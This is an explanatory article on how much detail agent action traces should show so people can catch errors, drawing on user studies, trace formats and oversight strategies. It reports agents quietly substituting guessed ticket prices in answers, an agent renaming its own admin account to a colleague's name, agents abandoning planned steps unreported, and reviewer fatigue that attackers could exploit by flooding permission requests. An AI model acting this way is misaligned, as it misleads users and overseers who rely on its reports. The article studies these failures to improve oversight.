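# Action traces for human oversight of AI agents: how much detail helps people find errors, and how much overwhelms them

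## What an agent's trace contains and how a reader uses it

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task, choosing its own actions. It opens web pages, runs code or edits files, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the expense. If the employer's expense system flags a hotel charge as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

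Agents make mistakes as they work, and the user has to judge whether the result is right. Many products therefore show the user a record of the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) call this record a trace in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. It can include the planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, citations and screenshots of the browser.

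People give tasks to agents to save effort, so many would rather check the result at the end than watch the run. Researchers call this check post-hoc verification. It is hard to decide how much the trace should contain, because a full trace is tiring to read and a short one can hide the step that went wrong.

### One step, written out

Agent frameworks log their work in different ways. One keeps a tree of operations with start and end times, another a plain list of messages. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, a system for checking web agents after a run, convert both kinds of log into a single format. A trace of n steps is an ordered sequence:

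T = (s1, ..., sn), where si = (oi, ri, ai, ui)

Each step is one cycle in which the agent observes, reasons and acts. The observation o is what the agent receives from its environment, usually a machine-readable version of the current page, sometimes with an error message or a confirmation from the previous action. The reasoning r is the text in which the model assesses the situation and picks its next action, though this text may not match what drove the choice. The action a is an operation, such as a click or a search, with its parameters. The URL u is the web address where the agent acted.

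Suppose an agent is looking for ticket prices at an aquarium. One step might look like this (the content is invented, the format is HANSEL's):

- **Observation:** the ticket page for a Saturday, with an adult price and a date menu, and no price for children in view.
- **Reasoning:** "There is no youth price here. I will open the ticket menu to look for one."
- **Action:** click(index=24)
- **Address:** the aquarium's ticket page.

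A real log is harder to read than this example. The observation is often a numbered list of page elements (links, boxes, text fields), and the action identifies its target only by its number in that list, such as "index=24". Someone who sees the action without the observation cannot tell what the agent clicked.

Zhang and colleagues use the address to group steps into pages. Consecutive steps at the same address form one page, and a later return to it counts as a new page. They also separate out the evidence steps, whose content a reader needs to check how the agent reached its answer. Search terms, filters and sort orders count as evidence, and so do the facts that went into the answer. Failed attempts, scrolling, blocked pages and fruitless retries do not. This rule removes a lot of clutter, but if the agent in a case like the one above never finds the youth price and makes one up, the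 rule also removes the failed search, which would be a useful warning.

### The layers of a trace: a family's aquarium passes

Most users see a trace through an interface with several layers rather than in that notation. Magentic-UI, a well-documented example, is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while a person can watch, interrupt or take over (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

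Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve employees of a large technology firm several tasks to run in Magentic-UI. In one of them, a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, wants to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. How much would annual passes save them, compared with daily tickets? The calculation itself is short:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket at age 5 + ticket at age 2) − cost of the passes

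The difficulty lies in finding the right ticket prices. When the agent could not find the youth price, it often estimated one, and because the family goes four times, a $5 error in the estimate changes the answer by $20. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use an average, one the maximum, and one weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Most of the completed attempts gave a wrong figure.

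The terms "requirement" and "assumption" help to sort these problems. A requirement is a condition that must hold for the answer to be correct. Here, the ticket prices have to be the aquarium's real ones. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer and that the user did not specify, such as the day of the visit or where the family lives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that Magentic-UI consistently treated the user as a non-resident at the aquarium, where a visitor has to tick a box to claim residency, but as a resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. The user had said nothing about residency, so the layout of the website seems to have determined the agent's assumption.

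Magentic-UI first shows the user a plan. Each entry has a title, some details and the name of the component that will do the work, such as a web browser agent or a coding agent. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before anything runs. Each action then appears as text next to a live view of the browser. The interface saves screenshots during the run, and the user can open the one for an action by clicking the icon beside it. When the agent completes a plan entry, the interface collapses the actions under a banner, "to not overwhelm the UI" as Mozannar and colleagues put it, and leaves a summary of them visible. The run ends with a final answer.

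A plan entry covers much more than a single step, as defined above. On WebVoyager, a set of browsing tasks on live websites, the median plan had two entries. The median successful run took 114 seconds, with events typically about five seconds apart. A rough calculation from these figures gives about twenty events for a two-entry plan.

The table below shows what each layer contains for the aquarium task. The estimated price, the varying prices and the residency assumption come from the study, and the other contents are illustrative.

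| Layer | What it would contain | Where an error could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the daily and annual prices, then calculate the difference | No entry mentions the day or residency, so the agent settles both during the run |
| Single actions | Open the ticket page, pick a date, scroll, run a short calculation | The estimated youth price takes up one line among routine clicks |
| Summary of a group of actions | "Collected ticket and pass prices" | One phrase covers both the published prices and the estimate |
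| Screenshots | The ticket page for one date, with the resident box empty | The picture is accurate, but the reader has to notice what is missing from it |
| Final answer | A saving in dollars and a short explanation | The arithmetic is right and one of its inputs is wrong |

These layers also differ as evidence, because the model writes the plan, the summaries and the final answer, while a screenshot comes from the browser. But screenshots can also be incomplete. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared material for a later study, they found that Magentic-UI had sometimes captured a page before it loaded, or had cited text further down the page than the screenshot showed. They had to retake those screenshots by hand.

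### Checking as a detection task

After reading some of these layers, the reader has to judge the output. In the simplest case, the output is right or wrong and the reader accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Detected error |

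Two rates summarise how well readers do:

error detection rate = detected errors ÷ all wrong outputs

false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all right outputs

To judge how well a reader checks an agent's work, we need to know both how many errors they detect and how often they reject correct work. Someone who rejects everything detects every error but is useless as a checker, because they also reject all the agent's good work. A better display should help readers detect more errors without a matching rise in false rejections.

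Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a less reliable guide because it depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 90 of 100 outputs are right, a reader who accepts all 100 without checking scores 90% but finds none of the errors. Experimenters usually include far more errors than that. Half of the outputs were wrong in both the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the same reader would have scored 50%. Accuracy measured in such an experiment therefore does not carry over directly to daily use.

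The studies also ask their participants for different things. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for a yes or no in their controlled study. In an earlier study, their participants could also answer that they had too little information to confirm the result, which the researchers came to regard as a valid answer for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to submit the correct answer, which is harder because they had to repair a wrong output as well as spot it. A reader of the aquarium trace may see that the youth price is an estimate and still not know the real price. Failing to repair an answer therefore counts against accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study, but would not in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' controlled study.

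Researchers compare displays by time, accuracy and confidence, and often express the difference as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected because small samples tend to exaggerate it. In an invented example, twelve readers average 230 seconds with one display and twelve others average 200 seconds with a second. The standard deviation is 60 seconds in both groups. Dividing the difference of −30 seconds by 60 gives −0.5, and the correction brings this to about −0.48. The minus sign means readers were faster with the second display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

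A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. In the invented case, the interval runs from roughly −1.3 to 0.3, so the second display could save a great deal of time or slow people down a little. Twenty-four readers are too few to tell which. Many studies of agent traces are about this size or smaller, so their intervals deserve as much attention as their main reported effects.

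Confidence is usually measured with a rating. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in their own verdict from 1 ("not at all confident") to 7 ("extremely confident"). High confidence is desirable when a reader has detected an error, but a 6 from a reader who accepted a wrong output suggests that they would not have looked again.

### What products show

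Commercial agents vary widely in how much of this record they provide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many of the agents that businesses deploy in their own workflows, public information did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Usage monitoring is separate from traces, and 12 of the 30 agents either had none or only notified users when they reached a limit.

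The survey relied on public documents, demos and any accounts the researchers could open. It included no experimental tests, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Products change quickly, so the counts describe them only at the time of the survey. Staufer and colleagues also found that two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part while the agent was running. The trace matters more for these agents because users have to wait until the end to check anything.

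Anthropic acknowledges in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) that too little information leaves people unable to tell whether an agent is on track, and that too much can overwhelm them with irrelevant detail. Its coding agent, Claude Code, displays a to-do list that updates as it works, which the company calls an attempt at a middle ground that will need more iteration. Google takes a firmer position and tells users of Antigravity, its platform for coding agents, to verify with "Artifacts, not logs". Scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, so the agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which are supposed to let a user check the logic at a glance. Google's claim is about convenience and leaves open whether people find more errors this way.

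In 2026, Claude Code stopped showing summaries of the model's thinking by default in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's release notes, though users can turn them back on in settings. A member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as bcherny said that most people did not look at the thinking and that leaving out the summaries made the product respond faster. He also said the change affected only the display.

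Another change brought complaints about file names. One user wrote that he had often known when to interrupt and add context from seeing which files Claude was reading. In reply, bcherny pointed to verbose mode, which the team had reworked to show full file paths again, with further detail available with a key press. Both positions are reasonable, since a default has to suit the many users who never open the details, but the few who do read them may be the ones who catch a mistake in time.

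In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and approves the whole plan up front instead of approving each action. Anthropic reports that users most want to exercise judgment over strategy. On the aquarium task, though, the user would review the plan before the agent failed to find the youth price. Agents also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of the model working in parallel. Such a run is not a single sequence from s1 to sn, and Anthropic says it is still exploring how users can follow and steer one.

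## Why complete step-by-step traces overwhelm readers

Most of what a web agent logs has little bearing on its answer. While designing HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues measured how much was evidence in 96 runs from two public sets of web tasks. Of these, 22 came from AssistantBench, whose questions need long searches of the open web, and 74 came from Online-Mind2Web, which tests navigation on real websites. An average run had 12.26 steps and visited 5.18 pages, but only 3.09 of the steps (25%) and 2.20 of the pages (42%) were evidence.

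### What fills the other steps

Two researchers independently read all 96 runs and labelled each step as evidence or not, counting both facts and search settings as evidence. A page counted as evidence if it had at least one evidence step. On Online-Mind2Web, half of the pages were evidence but only 26% of the steps were, because agents made many irrelevant clicks on relevant pages. On AssistantBench, both figures were below 25%.

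The two annotators mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.803 for steps and 0.878 for pages. If each annotator marked a quarter of the steps as evidence, for example, they would agree on 62.5% of steps by chance, and a kappa of 0.803 would mean they agreed on about 93%.

The remaining three quarters of the steps were navigation (loading home pages, scrolling), abandoned search paths, and failed actions. Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of each. The labelling took about 20 hours, or roughly twelve minutes per run. A user checking only one answer has less to do than an annotator, but even a twelve-step log evidently takes a while to read.

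The 25% figure comes from agents running on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, two 2025 models that got only about 40% of these tasks right. A better agent may waste fewer steps, which would change the figure. Someone checking for errors would probably also want to see failed searches, which Zhang and colleagues did not count.

A full log also contains many errors that no longer matter. *When to Intervene?* (2026) presents 1,259 agent runs, mostly web browsing and document editing, with 1,403 errors in them. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors, just over half, on their own. The agent visibly recognises the error in 553 of the recoveries, but not in the other 172. A reader who spots a wrong click therefore has to keep reading to learn whether the agent corrected it, sometimes without any remark in the log to help.

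### Twelve people and three tasks

In the study with the aquarium task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched each of the twelve employees use Magentic-UI for an hour. All twelve were familiar with agents, but none had used this one. After a demonstration and some practice, they started three tasks at once so the researchers could see them switch between runs. They thought aloud as they worked, and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Afterwards they ran a task of their own and gave an interview.

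| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 | The cart held extra items, and the log did not match it |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to an alphabetized file | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll to the site's appetizer section |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent guessed the youth price |

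Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, even though a person with the full trace was there to check. This count excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. The researchers also graded leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

On the aquarium task, the agent guessed the youth price in six runs. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived out of state. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

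Nine of the twelve participants complained that the reasoning text, screenshots and plans were long, repetitive and hard to divide into meaningful units. This mattered because eight of them wanted to do something else while the agent ran, mostly because it was slow. One participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Four appreciated the summaries and the links to screenshots when they returned to a run, so the complaint was more about the amount of material than about having a trace at all.

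Most people read selectively. Four focused on the final result, and another four checked only if something in the output looked wrong. Three had doubts about what the agent was doing but did not pursue them. One of these three saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants also changed what they counted as correct during the session. One noticed that the agent had saved five of the six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". Five wanted to add to their request once they had seen what was available, and three changed the format they had asked for. When technical problems came up on a restaurant's website, another participant asked for a comparison of several vendors instead. Readers whose requirements are still changing cannot check a trace against a fixed list, and a step that was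 irrelevant to their original request may become relevant when the request changes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that verbose review mechanisms leave people and agents error-prone. This is plausible, but their study could not test it because everyone used the same display and no group saw a shorter trace. The researchers also chose tasks that the agent sometimes got wrong, so 16 out of 31 does not indicate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

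### When reading is worth the effort

The participant who decided to trust the unofficial website may have been careless, or may have judged that checking was not worth the time. Reading a trace pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that reading finds the error, L is the loss that finding it avoids, and c is the cost of reading.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent gets one booking in five wrong, a careful reader finds half of the errors, and finding an error saves $40. Reading the trace then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 = $4 per run. The trace has 12 steps that take 20 seconds each to read, and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour. Reading therefore takes four minutes and costs $2, which is less than it saves. The table varies these assumptions.

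| Case | p | d | L | Steps to read | Expected saving | Cost of reading | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.5 | $40 | 12 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Long trace | 0.20 | 0.5 | $40 | 60 | $4.00 | $10.00 | No |
| Long trace, high stakes | 0.20 | 0.5 | $400 | 60 | $40.00 | $10.00 | Yes |
| More reliable agent | 0.05 | 0.5 | $40 | 12 | $1.00 | $2.00 | No |
| More reliable agent, short trace | 0.05 | 0.5 | $40 | 3 | $1.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
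| The same, but the short trace hides most errors | 0.05 | 0.2 | $40 | 3 | $0.40 | $0.50 | No |

With the starting values, reading a trace stops being worthwhile at 24 steps. The real limit is probably lower, because attention flags over a long text and d falls as c rises. The last two rows show why it is hard to shorten a trace well. Cutting it to a quarter of its length makes reading worthwhile again, but only if the shorter version keeps what the reader needs to find the error.

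When an agent becomes more reliable, people may stop checking its work. Over 1,000 runs, the first agent makes 200 errors and its readers catch 100. The more reliable agent makes 50, but nobody has a reason to read its 12-step traces, so all 50 go undetected. The user is still better off, with 50 undetected errors instead of 100. But the detection rate has dropped from 50% to zero, so nobody will catch an error that costs far more than $40 either.

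The formula leaves out false rejections, and it leaves out the option of doing the task oneself, which limits how long anyone should spend reading. It also assumes that people know p, d and L before they start. In practice they have to guess, and someone who overestimates the agent's reliability will read too little.

Before web agents, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong AI answers are often making a strategic choice, weighing the effort of checking the answer or doing the task alone against the ease of agreeing. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed this on unavoidable biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead thought that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much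 work as doing the task.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the mistake.

- **Harder task:** Highlighting the AI's path on the maze made no detectable difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where solving the maze unaided was most work. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too.
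- **Harder explanation:** Some participants got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"). They overrelied more than those who saw it highlighted, and about as much as those who got no explanation.
- **Easier explanation:** One version coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people did.
- **Higher reward:** Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.
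- **Perceived value:** People attached more value to explanations that were easier to understand, and to explanations in harder mazes.

The written directions are the closest thing here to a full agent trace. They were complete and accurate and they contained the error, but the reader had to match every word to a position in the maze, and that effort was enough to cancel the benefit. Errors in an agent's trace are often harder to spot, because a guessed ticket price looks like any other price, whereas a path through a wall is obviously wrong.

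### Experiments on too much detail

Detail takes time to read, and it may also distract the people who do read it. The classic evidence for this distraction predates language-model agents. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, that asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how the model calculated it, as a list of features with a dollar amount for each.

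Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't, even though it showed why the price was too high. This happened in the first experiment and in the second, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels. It did not happen in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the effect returned except among participants who also got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

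Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues interpret this as information overload, in which people busy with the model's workings did not notice how odd the apartment was. Anchoring is a competing explanation, because participants in the first two experiments had just guessed what the model would predict, and those who could see its workings guessed closer to its inflated price. The effect still appeared when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, which favours overload. The model in that experiment used only two of each apartment's eight features, so even a short formula was enough to produce the effect. However, reading a price formula is very different from reading a record of steps.

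More recent experiments with language models have less clear-cut results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who got an explanation gave the correct answer only 17.2% of the time, less often than those who got none.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) bears more directly on length. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the model's full reasoning, and a third saw the answers with a summary of the reasoning. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

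| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 47% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | about 48% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | about 45% | 60.4% |

The middle column follows from the other two, because half of the answers were right. With the full reasoning, acceptance of right answers rose by 15 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong ones rose by about two, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The full reasoning seems to have reduced false rejections without helping anyone find errors. This is a milder conclusion than that of Palod and colleagues, who describe the full reasoning as persuasive but uninformative because it makes people accept more answers regardless of correctness. Participants who saw the summary were no better at finding errors. However, the participants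 could not look anything up, and a user who can open the source pages is in a stronger position.

In two studies, people reported that long reasoning was hard to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that makes its reasoning public, as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the options, while summaries fell in the middle. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who worked through an example that contained errors. Several found it too long and wanted a summary. Four could not connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept branching off and correcting itself. One participant began with the plan, another went to the key assumptions, and another treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling,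 so a single fixed selection of steps would not have suited them all. Chen and colleagues ran the survey to gather requirements for their own tool, and neither study's finding shows whether people catch more errors with less text.

Some evidence also favours plain step-by-step text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same kinds of problem in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the traces. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct traces. With a format that states a plan first and then carries it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each person judged each format for errors only once, so the exact gaps may not hold up with more data. The traces also averaged fewer than four steps. People can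 read everything at that length, and extra structure may just get in the way.

Developers, too, may understand raw records better than the complaints suggest. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugging tool for coding agents that adds a one-sentence summary to each event and shows every change to the code. Developers answered questions about what an agent had done in a run, and the median score was 67% with the tool and 64% in the control group.

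Some errors are hard to find in a trace of any length because they consist of something missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave 800 people one piece of AI reasoning each, about a moral judgment on a scene in a picture. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% where it included an invented detail, and 39.4% where a necessary step was removed. When there was no error, 15.5% still reported one. Participants also agreed with the conclusion almost as much when a step was missing (4.00 on a seven-point scale) as when the reasoning was sound (4.21). The tuna recipes are a similar case, since the agent's mistake was failing to scroll.

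## How people check agents during and after a run

People who use agents at work decide for themselves when to read a trace and how closely, unlike participants in a laboratory study, who are given one to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents in their jobs, 12 of them daily. Before a run, the developers set limits and worked out a plan with the agent. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards, relying more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full reviews.

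Interviews can show what people say they do and why, but not how many errors they miss. These interviews took place in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and people who hand over longer jobs may need different habits.

The table compares four points at which a person can step in.

| Type of check | What the person sees | Cost in attention | What it can still prevent |
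|---|---|---|---|
| Steering before the run | Settings, instructions and the plan | Time spent foreseeing problems that may never come up | Misunderstood goals and forbidden actions, but not bad choices that first arise during the run |
| Approving single actions | One proposed action, sometimes with a reason | An interruption for every request | Harm from that action, such as a deletion, but not a wrong fact in the answer |
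| Watching live | Actions and reasoning as they appear | Attention for the whole run | Errors that have not yet spread, if the person spots them in time |
| Checking afterwards | The result, and as much of the trace as the person opens | Reading time, which the person can limit | Use of a wrong result, but not actions that have already taken effect |

### Steering before the run

Some of the developers put a lot of work into configuring the agent. They listed things it must never delete, or maintained a file of standing instructions that explained the codebase. Others used the default settings. Many also drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. When planning didn't lead the agent to the right idea, one developer wrote the key lines of code by hand and gave them to the agent as a starting point. This effort shortens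 later review, because a change to one small function is much quicker to check than a change spread across many files.

It is hard to know what to specify. Passi and Singh describe the same problem in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork with a team that tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work. The team disagreed about how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. With the minimal prompt, the agent chose its own methods, and some of its choices were bad. The maximal prompt took much more preparation, and the team's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment,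 the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one.

After a run, several of the interviewed developers also assumed that if the plan looked good, the work was good too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with action logs in 2,646 real coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned, which makes the plan a poor record of what happened. The true figure may be lower, because a language model extracted many of the planned steps from the agents' prose, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the text. A departure from the plan is not much of a warning sign, since sessions that strayed further from it were no more likely to need later corrections from the developer.

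*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of failures in real use, proposes that interfaces should track the user's expectations for how the agent does the task. The user would then oversee changes to those expectations during the run instead of approving each action. On the aquarium task, such an interface might ask before the agent replaced a published price with an estimate. It would need to recognise that the estimate went against the user's expectations, which is harder than recognising a command that deletes files. Users' accounts are a good source of ideas like this because they describe failures that researchers might not think to test, but they can only include failures that users noticed.

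### Approving single actions

When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions. Passi and Singh quote the announcement as a typical example of relying on the user as the safety mechanism.

A permission request can work well when the proposed action is visibly wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking him up in the company chat, the agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, so two permission requests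 would have given a person the chance to stop both. Almost anyone would have questioned the renaming, but the message would have looked fine unless the request showed its recipient.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in coding work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's full data set contains 355,942 actions from 5,851 sessions, and 1,148 of the actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. The median session had 59 actions, and approving all of them could take a developer as much work as doing the job by hand.

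*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers get tired, so asking them too often can let more harmful actions through, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding them with requests. In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes 100 actions, four of them harmful. One system asks about the ten that look riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones, and its alert reviewer stops 80% of the harmful actions they see, or 2.4 on average. A second system asks about all 100, and its tired reviewer stops 40% of the harmful ones, or 1.6 on average.

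first system: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 harmful actions stopped

second system: 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 harmful actions stopped

The reviewer in the second system sees every harmful action but stops fewer of them. This result depends on how quickly the reviewer's attention falls. If the reviewer still stopped 70%, the total would be 2.8 harmful actions stopped, and asking about every action would be better.

How closely people look at a request also depends on the situation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they weighed the risk and context when deciding whether to grant permission, and did much the same when deciding how closely to watch the agent afterwards. Several skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too long or there was too much of it. Adding a longer explanation to each request may therefore achieve little.

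Many errors never trigger a request for permission. The agent that guessed a youth ticket price did not need permission to do so, and a system that asked before every purchase would not have caught the guess.

### Watching the agent live

Many of the Magentic-UI users had wanted to do something else during a run, and the developers in the interviews usually did something else. Those who looked at the reasoning or the action log skimmed it to check that the work roughly matched what the agent said it was doing. Otherwise they relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people watch so little partly because the tasks are small and there is little to see when the agent finishes quickly.

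The developers also had trouble fixing a run once it had gone wrong. One said that giving the agent the right information midway did not get it back on track, so they had to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again. Developers who expect to start over have less reason to watch the agent while it works.

Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring causes as much information overload as checking later, and adds a time limit. They want interfaces to show a few cues that a person can act on. In their laboratory example, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, a biologist can see at a glance that an earlier stage went wrong.

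But some errors don't show in the plot. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame and the plot still looks plausible. The team also examined the records only after the runs, so the example shows a good cue but doesn't test whether anyone would notice it during a run.

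The best argument for watching live is that errors tend to start early. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In the runs where they could measure it, the first fault that led to the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 50-step run, that would mean a fault at about step 9 and roughly 33 steps to catch it. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. A person watching would often have had time to find this evidence before the failure.

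Finding the error would not have been enough, however. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any of the 95. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. To rescue a run, a person has to correct both the belief and the action. Restarting the agent from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. This fits the experience of the developer who rewrote the prompt before starting again.

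A language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. For the 88 runs that already had human labels, the model placed the fault within one step of the human label 59% of the time, though the two labels do not mean exactly the same thing. A bigger problem with using these figures is that all the runs had failed. Successful runs may also contain evidence that seems to contradict the agent, and a person who stepped in whenever it appeared might interrupt a lot of good work.

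Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise the result, the choice of strategy affected how often users met problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. They give no figures, but the distinction matters:

uncorrected problems = problems met × share left uncorrected

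Suppose one strategy exposes users to ten problematic actions and another to four, and users correct half of them in both cases. The second leaves two problems uncorrected instead of five, though its users are no better at correcting them. A strategy may therefore make a system safer without making users better at checking it. An experiment that counts only uncorrected problems would not show whether users faced fewer problems or corrected a larger share of them.

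### Checking the finished work

Unlike someone watching live, a person checking after the run can take as long as they like and look things up. The developers talked about this kind of checking more than any other. Many started with a diff, which marks the changes between the old and new versions of the code, and went to the most important files first.

The developers checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Reading the code was slow because they had not written it themselves, and even changing a font size could take a while. When they asked the agent to fix something, they had to review the code again because the agent might have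 changed other parts too.

Besides judging the work by its plan, the developers used three rules of thumb:

- **If the tests pass, the code is right.** Test results are much quicker to read than code. Several developers added that this works only if the tests are good. One said that with tests that fully captured what the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- **A quick look will reveal a problem.** One developer skimmed the names of functions for anything that did not belong. Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program and checked that the main parts were there. This is probably better at finding a missing part than a wrong number inside one.
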